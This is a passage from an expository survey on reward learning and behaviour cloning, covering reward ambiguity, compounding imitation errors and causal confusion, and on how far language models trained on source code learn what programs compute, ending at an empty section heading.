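Narrowing the reward class can remove such oddities. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that may depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. No two rewards in this class differ only by redistribution, and the class excludes the −599 reward.

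But the restriction doesn't settle what the man with the lamp wants. A reward of 1/γ for each minute that begins with the lamp lit depends only on the state, so the restriction allows it. Under the old wiring, it predicts the same pressing as the reward for presses, because the light always comes one step after the press and discounting brings 1/γ back to 1. Regardless of how the man behaves, a designer who goes further and allows only rewards for states will conclude that he wants light, and one who allows only rewards for actions will conclude that he wants to press the switch.

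Skalse and Abate warn that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. They also consider preferring simple rewards, which works with high probability if true rewards tend to be simple and the remaining simple candidates lead to similar decisions. The rewards for pressing and for light are both simple.

### Watching the same agent elsewhere

Watching the man for one evening with the new wiring would show what he wants. If he keeps pressing in the dark, he wants to press, and if he stops, he wants light.

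Amin and Singh build a method on this idea. They first set aside the ambiguity that no observation could remove. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The remaining ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments.

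In one example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths. Putting walls in new places lets us tell these explanations apart. In one layout, the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If the agent discounts by 0.8 per step and stays where it ends up, and no other square has a reward, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) times as much as x.

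An experimenter who could build any environment at all would need surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

- It pairs off the states and lets the agent choose within each pair. Each new environment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
- It then offers the agent, in every other state, a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that state lies between the two.

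The agent makes many of these choices in one environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of one percent, it takes 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to adjust the odds.

Real experimenters can't move people from any state to any other at will. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated a learner that could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner had to estimate all hundred values and was scored on its largest error. With a single maze, the lowest error in many attempts was more than 5. A learner that chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible reached an error of about 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that generated mazes at random had an error of about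 0.97, also after 25 mazes, and seemed to have stopped improving.

Collections of finished work are more like the random mazes. Programmers solve similar problems under different conditions, which gives a learner some of the variety it needs, but nobody chose those conditions to distinguish one purpose from another. The programmers also had different goals, while Amin and Singh's method relies on observing one agent with one fixed reward. Their proofs assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. The second assumption would already settle the lamp example in favour of light.

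### What the demonstrator's errors reveal

A demonstrator who sometimes chooses badly can be more informative than a perfect one. Suppose a guest takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and dishwater 10%, and the learner knows that the guest is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The difference in value between two drinks is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Tea is worth ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more than coffee, and coffee is worth ln(30/10), or about 1.10, more than dishwater. The learner can therefore rank all three drinks and tell how much their values differ.

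The constant reward also no longer fits the guest's behaviour, since it predicts that the guest will take each drink a third of the time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to argue against the common belief that IRL can never identify a reward. Whether IRL can identify one depends on the environment and on the model of how the agent chooses.

The same effect appears when people compare pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrating one. Skalse and colleagues find that perfectly consistent comparisons between short stretches of behaviour reveal less about the reward than comparisons with Boltzmann noise. Consistent comparisons show only the order of the options, but Boltzmann noise makes errors more frequent when two options are close, so the error rate also shows how close they are.

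This information is only as accurate as the assumed model of the noise. If the true β is 2, the gaps between the drinks are half as large as the learner thinks, though their order is still right. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly if it has β wrong, but not if it is wrong about the demonstrator's choices in any other way that affects behaviour. Noise doesn't help with the lamp, because a man who presses the switch in 90% of minutes fits the reward for pressing and the reward for light equally well.

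### Acting without knowing which reward is right

If the learner can't get more data, it still has to do something. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose to judge each possible decision by the most it could lose under any reward in the set, and to take the decision for which that loss is smallest:

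choose x to minimise max L(r, x), over all rewards r in the feasible set

where L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward.

A robot facing the rewired lamp, with only the rewards for pressing and for light in the set, could lose a full point per minute whether or not it presses the switch. Deciding by coin toss each minute would lose half a point on average under either reward. If the robot could also press the switch and light a second lamp, it would do that, because the loss would be 0.2 points under either reward. The robot still wouldn't know what the man wanted, but it would know how much he could lose as a result.

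Lazzati and Metelli test the approach on a simulated three-lane road, where an imaginary person called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much more Alice would get from always steering right than from always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between single trips. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards consistent with this evidence allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner estimates the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. A learner that picked one of these rewards at random could be off by as much as 1.64.

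The range includes negative numbers, so the six pieces of feedback don't even establish which way of steering Alice prefers. The calculation is useful mainly because it reveals this uncertainty, whereas a single reward from the set would have given a definite answer and hidden it.

Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* addresses the related problem of transferring an expert's behaviour to new environments when many rewards explain it. A centroid is an average, and planning with an average of rewards maximises average performance across them instead of guarding against the worst case. If the reward for pressing and the reward for light have equal weight, each choice at the rewired lamp is worth half a point, so averaging gives no reason to prefer either.

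### Inferring a goal from a finished state

The learners discussed so far watch the demonstrator act, but a learner given finished work sees only what the actions left behind. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues study this case in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They start from the problem that a designer writing a reward function has to include everything the robot should avoid as well as what it should do, because anything left out has no effect on the reward. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a household robot that breaks things while cleaning because its reward function left them out. But people have already arranged the house to suit themselves, so its present state contains information about what they want.

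To use that information, the learner asks how likely someone with reward R would be to leave the house in the state it finds. Let s₁ be the state when the person began, sₙ the state the robot sees, and π_R the behaviour that R predicts. Then

P(sₙ | R) = Σ P(s₁) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π_R(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁) τ(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

The sum runs over every sequence of earlier states and actions that could have ended in sₙ. Each term multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each action and of its result. Rewards that make the observed state more likely explain it better.

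Consider a vase in the middle of a room. The quickest way across goes straight through it, and a broken vase stays broken. Suppose a resident who doesn't care about the vase takes the direct route half the time, while one who does care blunders into it on 1% of crossings. After ten crossings the vase is still whole. Only one kind of past could have led to this, a detour every time, so the probabilities are

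0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The vase is about 900 times as likely to be intact if the resident cares about it as if they don't. A robot could conclude that it should walk around the vase too, though it has never seen anyone do so or been told about the vase.

The inference depends on knowing the dynamics. An intact vase reveals nothing about what the resident wanted if it is made of steel or stands in a corner that nobody passes. The learner also needs an idea of how long the resident has been active, since a vase that survives one crossing is much weaker evidence than one that survives ten. Knowing the dynamics also helps the learner separate intended results from by-products. A learner that knows how planing works can explain the shavings on a carpenter's floor by the carpenter's wish for a smooth board, without supposing that the carpenter wanted shavings.

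Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, using the causal-entropy model of choice, and tested it in small, simple grid environments with known dynamics. From the initial state alone, it could infer side effects to avoid and preferences about how the environment should be organised. With four possible moves at each step, twenty steps already allow about a trillion sequences of past actions. A program can save work by merging sequences that pass through the same state, but realistic settings have far too many states for that to be enough.

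In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the full sum with learned approximations. One neural network condenses each state into a short list of features. Others estimate what the person probably did just before and which state that action started from, and the algorithm chains these estimates to simulate plausible pasts. A post on the research-news site AIhub gives the example of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. Very few behaviours end in that position, so the position alone is strong evidence that the cheetah was trying to balance. In such physical simulations, the algorithm could reproduce a particular skill after seeing one state.

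That state came from an optimal policy for the skill, which makes the test easier. Most finished objects fit more possible aims than a balancing cheetah does, and their makers did not act optimally. Learning the dynamics also introduces errors, and Skalse and Abate show that even a slightly wrong model of the dynamics can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong reward.

Two rewards that predict the same behaviour also can't be told apart by looking at a finished state. The reward affects the sum over pasts only through the behaviour it predicts, so both rewards give every possible final state the same probability. A robot that enters the room under the old wiring and finds the lamp lit can conclude that somebody pressed the switch, but not whether they did it for the light.

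## When does copied behaviour fail in new conditions?

A learner can also ignore goals and copy the demonstrator's actions. In the one-step setting of Joshi and colleagues, a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. But when a learner drives a car or writes a program word by word, each action partly determines what it faces next. If the learner lets the car drift toward the kerb, the next camera image is taken from near the kerb, and recordings of a careful human driver may contain no such image.

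### How small errors build up

Suppose a driver trained to copy a human takes the wrong action in one in 10,000 of the situations the human met, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The earlier that mistake happens, the more steps it gets wrong. On average, the driver gets about half a step wrong on a trip of 100 steps and about 48 wrong on a trip of 1,000, so a trip ten times as long has nearly a hundred times as many wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be only 0.01 and 0.1.

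Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a copy's loss grows at most with the square of the task's length. If the copy errs at a rate of ε in situations the expert encounters, and each of H steps is worth at most one point, it can lose on the order of εH² points. Some environments with only three states produce losses of this size.

The usual remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into. The best-known version is DAgger (short for "data aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, developers let the learner act, ask the expert for the correct action in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat. A learner that drifts toward the kerb then gets examples of steering away from it.

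How much DAgger helps depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let μ be the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In an empty car park μ may be a point or two, but on a mountain road one wrong action may lose the rest of the trip. DAgger's guaranteed limit on loss grows with μH, where H is the length of the task. The limit is therefore proportional to H when mistakes are easy to correct, and no better than that of plain copying when they are not. DAgger also needs an expert who can still answer questions, and the author of an old program is usually unavailable.

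### Counting failed runs instead of failed steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that part of the quadratic loss came from how researchers trained and analysed the copies. An error rate of 1% over runs of 100 steps could mean one mistake in every run, or a hundred mistakes in one run out of a hundred. If mistakes can't be undone, the first kind of copy may fail every time, while the second loses only 1% of the score. The older analysis limited only the average number of mistakes per step, so it had to allow for the worse case.

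Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in a run, so it fits whole runs. Foster and colleagues prove that, if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, this limits the share of runs in which the copy ever departs from the expert. Until the first departure, copy and expert pass through the same states. The share is therefore the same whether one measures it on the expert's runs or on the copy's own, and errors have no chance to multiply between the two. The loss is at most

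8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of policies the learner considers, δ the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and R the highest total reward a run can earn. With 1,024 policies and 95% confidence, about 8,500 runs are enough to get within 1% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, R itself grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length and not to its square. In this setting, no method can guarantee a better rate in general, even if it can question the expert.

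The result requires the true expert to be among the policies considered. It also requires the copy to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise the number of policies considered, |Π|, grows with the length of the run, and the quadratic loss returns. An expert who varies their choices is harder to copy, and if every step earns reward, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length.

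Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with copies that had the same network design as their experts. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the copy fell short of the expert's score by a percentage that did not grow with the length of the run. The percentage did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer strings.

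A copy often can't represent everything its expert does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning kept up on an easy simulated walker but fell behind on a humanoid and a dog, and that its losses depended strongly on the length of the run, more so than DAgger's. The paper suggests that this mismatch between copy and expert may matter more than a shortage of data, in which case more recordings of the same expert would not fix the problem.

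The problem is worse for robots whose actions are continuous, such as forces or angles. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the new guarantee doesn't suit these robots, because it requires the learner to match the expert's policy more closely than is feasible. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs a case in which errors can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps, or about a millionfold in 20 steps. Predicting k actions at once from one observation, called action chunking, lowers this to the order of (k + 1) to the power H/k, provided that the copy fits the expert well over each chunk. For k = 5, that is 1,296 over the same 20 steps. A policy that chose one action at a time from delayed observations achieved the same reduction, so the benefit comes from predicting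 from earlier states rather than from committing to several actions.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A copy can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the network that can't see the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

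Suppose the driver brakes for ten seconds in front of a pedestrian and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The brake light is on in all but the first of the 100 pictures, so a rule based only on the light is wrong once per stop. A lit bulb is also much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But when a network that has learned this rule drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is already on, so it never starts braking.

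De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. One set of copies received the ordinary state of the task, and another also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The copies with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen recordings better than the ordinary copies did, but scored lower when playing the game.

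De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues as further evidence. It showed the same reversal in a realistic video game, using two networks of the same design, one of which also received the car's past positions as input.

| | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
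| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove little more than half as far, so a developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would have picked the worse driver. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 around the higher average. The results match the pattern causal confusion would produce, but the experiment doesn't prove that it was the cause.

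Statistical tests on the recordings may not identify the right features either. In MountainCar, the irrelevant feature shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's action, and the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A standard test measures how much information each feature still shares with the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. On this measure, all three features fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none was a cause. The test fails because the previous state and action already determine the current state, so a real cause adds no new information.

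The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to experiment. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network that can act on any of these sets by ignoring the other features, and then find the right set in one of two ways:

- They let the network act on different sets and compare the total scores.
- They ask the expert what to do in the states where the different versions disagree most.

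On MountainCar and the hopping robot, comparing scores identified the true causes and brought the copies close to normal performance within tens of attempts. Questioning the expert also identified the causes, with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot to reach similar scores. On the Atari games, comparing scores worked but questioning the expert did not.

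Both methods use information that the recordings lack, either a score or further answers from the expert. They also need the learner to represent each relevant feature separately. Scrambling together the three numbers that describe MountainCar lowered the score after 20 questions from -140 to -165.

### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a common form of causal confusion that can occur without an indicator light or on-screen number showing the previous action. A driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, so the recording contains a run of braking followed by a run of throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one where the light changes, but on the road it would never set off.

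The "copycat" problem, in which a learner repeats the expert's last action, is likely when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees. Two successive camera images are often enough for that. In driving, a single image doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving, but adding a second one lets the learner copy the last action.

Wen and colleagues tested for the problem in six simulated robot tasks by measuring how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the copies' actions were more predictable than the experts'. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the copy. More predictable copies also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some copies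 of a running robot never started to move.

Their solution trains a second network to predict the previous action from the copy's internal summary of what it sees, while the copy is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because the next action is often the same. So they also give the second network the correct next action, which trains the copy to discard only the information that the two actions don't share. This improved performance considerably without any new contact with the expert or the environment. It works because the researchers already knew which feature was misleading, which nobody may know for a new collection of recordings.

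### What the demonstrator could see

Sometimes the real cause of the behaviour is missing from the recordings. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a learner studies human driving from drone footage of a highway. Each driver watches the tail light of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show the tail lights.

In a simplified driving example, the car in front slows down half the time. The driver behind accelerates whenever the front car isn't slowing, and only then, so they always keep a good distance and earn α points. The footage shows only that drivers accelerate half the time, for no visible reason. A clone that reproduces this frequency accelerates at random, so it keeps a good distance half the time and earns 0.5α on average. More footage wouldn't improve the clone, because it would only confirm how often drivers accelerate.

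Inferring a reward from the same footage doesn't solve the problem. The drivers kept a good distance whether or not they accelerated, so a learner that estimates the effects of actions directly from the footage will conclude that accelerating doesn't affect the distance.

A hidden influence on the driver is harmless if it affects the result only through the driver's actions. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, accelerating always gives the better distance, but the driver accelerates only 90% of the time because of random slips. A clone that also accelerates 90% of the time slips at the same rate and with the same loss, so it earns 0.9α, the same as the driver.

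### Showing the learner where to look

To remedy this, researchers have recently tried to record what the demonstrator was paying attention to. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. During training, they penalised the network when the parts of the image that activated it most differed from the parts the person had looked at. Because the eye-tracking data is used only in training, the finished copy doesn't need an eye tracker.

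The method scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning on Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen, and 13.0% higher on the normal games. In the driving simulator, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting.

The method reduces the damage but does not remove it. On the game Q*bert, displaying the previous action lowered the plain clone's score from about 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840, recovering a little under half of the loss. On two of the 15 confounded games, Road Runner and UpNDown, gaze training made almost no difference. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for the copycat problem, where the misleading pattern lies in the order of events rather than in one part of the image.

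Demonstrators can also say directly what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people teaching a robot arm put markers on the relevant objects and name them aloud. The training then hides everything else in the camera images. A second network learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

In a simulated test, the robot saw demonstrations of picking up a red block from the left or right of a table and then had to pick one up from the middle. After 120 demonstrations it almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates what the labels alone contributed, because the robot also trained on labelled images of randomly placed blocks, without actions, and had probably seen blocks in the middle before.

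A study with ten people tested whether adding markers and speech to demonstrations is worthwhile when time is short. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then used about seven minutes of each kind of teaching to train robots to put a cup under a coffee machine whose position varied. The robot taught with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time after 13 demonstrations, compared with about 40% for the robot taught with 15 plain ones. Eight of the ten participants had dealt with robots before, which may have helped them choose what to mark. Dai and colleagues point out that a teacher may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one, and the robot would then learn the wrong features.

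### When copying is enough

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a clone earns the same expected reward as its demonstrator if three conditions hold. The clone's inputs must include every recorded feature that directly influenced the demonstrator's actions, no hidden factor may influence both the actions and the outcome, and the clone must choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator, given those inputs. This holds for every reward function, so a clone can do a job as well as its demonstrator without any information about what the job is.

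The theorem assumes that the learner knows these probabilities exactly, but real recordings give only estimates. If the camera shows the pedestrian, the dashboard example can meet both conditions. An exact clone would brake in the picture where the pedestrian is visible and the light is still off. But that picture occurs only once per stop, so a clone that fails to brake there can still fit the recordings almost perfectly. The recordings therefore need enough examples of the rare moments when following the right cue and following the convenient one would lead to different actions.

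Copying can work despite hidden factors if the learner uses the right inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test for choosing them, based on a diagram of what influences what. In one of their diagrams, the learner can't copy the first of two actions correctly, but a well-chosen second action makes up for the error. Across 10,000 random models that fitted this diagram, choosing inputs by the test left an average gap of 0.04% between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's. The gap was 0.26% when the learner used every visible feature, and 0.27% when it used only the visible features that had directly influenced the demonstrator. However, somebody has to supply the diagram, and for some diagrams the test shows that no choice of inputs guarantees a good copy.

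These guarantees also assume that the clone works in the demonstrator's environment. A clone of the man with the lamp switch would keep pressing it after the rewiring, even if the man had wanted light. To do better, the clone would have to see the wiring and have recordings from after the change.

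## Does the text of programs reveal what they compute?

Source code leaves out much less than the drone footage of the highway, which lacked the tail lights that the drivers were reacting to. A program's text and input, together with the rules of the programming language, normally determine its output. But a model that learns only from source code has to infer those rules from the code. Whether it can do so is a question about semantics, which comes before any question about what a program is for.

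### Java without a compiler

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that the text of programs can't reveal what they compute. Most of the paper is about natural language understanding (NLU) in English, but one of its thought experiments uses Java, a programming language. In it, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets no compiler, the software that translates Java into instructions a machine can carry out, and no sample inputs or outputs. After any amount of training, it has to execute a new program and give the correct output.

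Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and make it unfair on purpose. The training data contains nothing about how to run a program, so more code of the same kind would not help. If every Java compiler swapped the meanings of + and − tonight, the code already on GitHub would not change, and a model trained on it would learn the same thing as before.

However, programmers wrote the code knowing what + does. If + had always meant minus and − had meant plus, they would have written "total = price − tax" instead of "total = price + tax", so a learner with some idea of how prices and taxes combine could work out which symbol means addition. Comments often explain in English what the next line does. Real collections of code also contain tests, and a test that 2 + 2 equals 4 includes the output of the addition.

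Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests. But they count the tests as information beyond the form of the text, and they think a developer would have to enable the learner to recognise and interpret them. This leaves open how much a perfect learner could learn from tests, and whether an ordinary next-word predictor can use them without special help.

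### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) study a perfect learner in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a program that sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3 gives the learner evidence about what "set" means.

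Merrill and colleagues give the learner the most favourable conditions they can. It may ask whether any two expressions have the same value at any place in any program, and it always gets a true answer. Real code contains only the assertions that programmers wrote, so anything that is impossible to learn with unlimited questions is also impossible to learn from those assertions.

They then define what it would take to "emulate" the meaning of a language. A first procedure, μ, takes an expression, asks a finite number of questions and writes a summary. A second procedure, δ, can't ask anything. It gets two summaries and the surrounding code, or context, and has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value there. For all expressions e and e′ and every context in which both are valid, the requirement is

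e and e′ have the same value in the context ⇔ δ(μ(e), μ(e′), context) = yes

The same pair of procedures must work for every language on a given list, because the learner doesn't know in advance which language it will get.

Assertions are enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Simple arithmetic has it, since 2 + 6 equals 8 in any sum. The first procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, checks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first that does. For both 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 it stops at "8", so the summaries match. The search always ends, because it will reach the expression itself if nothing earlier matches, but it may take an enormous number of checks.

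Variables can make an expression's value depend on where it appears. After "x = 2", the expression x + 6 equals 8, but elsewhere it may equal something else. Merrill and colleagues use this to construct a family of languages that no learner can emulate. Each program contains a number n and checks whether n is less than M. M is fixed within each language and infinite in one of them, but the learner isn't told its value. The learner has to decide in which programs the check gives the same result as writing "True".

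If M is infinite, the two are always the same. A learner can ask only finitely many questions about this language, and the answer is "same" every time. Suppose the largest n it asked about was 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 1,001, so it would have written the same summaries. But the check for n = 1,001 fails when M is 1,001 and succeeds when M is infinite, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages. Asking more questions only moves the failure to a larger n.

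The result depends on M having no upper limit and on a standard that allows no errors. If n never exceeded a million, the learner could find M to the accuracy it needs in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. A learner that is wrong only about astronomically large numbers fails the definition, just as one that knows nothing does. The proof therefore shows that assertions are not always enough, but it does not show how much of an ordinary programming language a model could learn from them. It also does not account for the variable names and comments in real code.

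### Looking inside a model that writes programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) test an ordinary next-word predictor using a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

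The training text contains 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Each program follows five pairs of grids that show the robot's world before and after the program runs. The text never shows the grid between two instructions. When given five new pairs, a model with 350 million parameters trained on this text wrote a program that fitted all five pairs 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard used probes to test whether the model keeps track of the robot while it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the numbers inside a model. The facts here were the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The most powerful probe scored an average of 82.3% across the three.

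The probe might be working out the robot's states itself, though. If the model stored only a list of the instructions so far, a probe could learn to follow them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean, recalculated where the robot would go, and trained new probes to find the new states in the same internal numbers. If those numbers contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

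| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, which is evidence that the model had learned something about the real meanings. But the differences are much smaller than the headline scores, so 82.3% greatly overstates what the probe shows about the model. Swapping left and right is also a demanding comparison, since without obstacles the new path is a mirror image of the old one. Memorizing the training programs can't fully explain the results either, because every training program had at least six instructions, and the best probe could find the robot's direction about 87% to 89% of the time after one to five instructions.

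This experiment differs from the Java thought experiment because every training program came with inputs and outputs. But nobody told the model what the grids were, which answers Bender and Koller's claim that somebody would have to teach the learner how to interpret tests.

Jin and Rinard also removed the outputs, but only after training, by replacing them with empty grids and making the model read the original program. The best probe's score for the state after the next instruction fell from 82.3% to 63.8%, mostly because the model had not yet read that instruction and had little basis for guessing it without outputs. For the state after the last instruction the model had read, the score was 82.5%, compared with 85.6% with the outputs present. However, a probe for the left-right swap scored 82.4%, so the evidence that the model was doing the tracking is weaker here. Only the probe for the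 reassigned instructions still scored clearly lower, at 77.7%.

### Filling in a missing operator

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, come closer to the thought experiment. They tested models that had learned to fill in blanked-out pieces of code, without any data from running it. A function that compares two numbers might return true if a == b and false otherwise. Swapping the two results doesn't change what the function does if == ("equals") also becomes != ("does not equal"). Ahmed and colleagues made such swaps in real Java code, blanked out the operator and had the models predict it.

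The best model, GraphCodeBERT, restored the operator in 88% of the original programs and 68% of the swapped ones. It got both versions of the same program right 65% of the time. Guessing operators by frequency never exceeded 38% in a thousand simulations. Replacing the names of local variables with meaningless ones made almost no difference. In about 55% of the cases, neither version of the condition appeared in the training code, and the model still got both right in 53% of those cases.

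Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to programmers writing code for other programmers to read. There is often one natural way to write the code for a given computation, so a model that learns which code is usual also learns something about what code does. The argument about swapped compilers is weak on this point.

But the task requires much less than running a program. Code that checks whether something is missing usually goes on to create it, and a model that has learned this pattern can often pick the right operator without calculating any values. The errors fit this explanation. When the results are swapped, "less than" has to become "greater than or equal to", but the models often left out the "or equal to". The two operators differ only when the numbers are equal, and the rest of the code may contain nothing that points to that case.

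### How far current models can execute code

Large models can now do much of what Bender and Koller's test requires. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on 400 cases based on Python and C++ programs, with no tools for running code. Each case included a short run and a long run of the same program, such as one run on a string of five characters and another on a string of 1,002. The models had to predict exact output and give the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the long run and again when the loop ended.

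| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables mid-loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best scores are probably higher now. Both models do much better with reasoning, which lets them write out intermediate steps before they answer.

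Accuracy drops on longer runs, but these may also involve larger numbers and different branches of the program, so length alone may not explain the drop. The hardest programs came from a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and no other model setting answered any correctly.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can follow rules that conflict with what they have learned. They gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language, along with a formal statement of its rules. Under the usual rules, the best models predicted a program's final state with up to 90% accuracy. In another version, + meant subtraction and − meant addition, and other operators were swapped similarly. Changes of this kind and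 more complex programs lowered accuracy by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When the models had to write out every step of a run, the best got 35% right.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on familiar associations rather than the rules they are given. That matters for anyone who wants a model to work in an unfamiliar language. But the thought experiment was about learning what + normally means, and a model that still adds when told that + means subtract has certainly learned that.

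### Text, traces and practice

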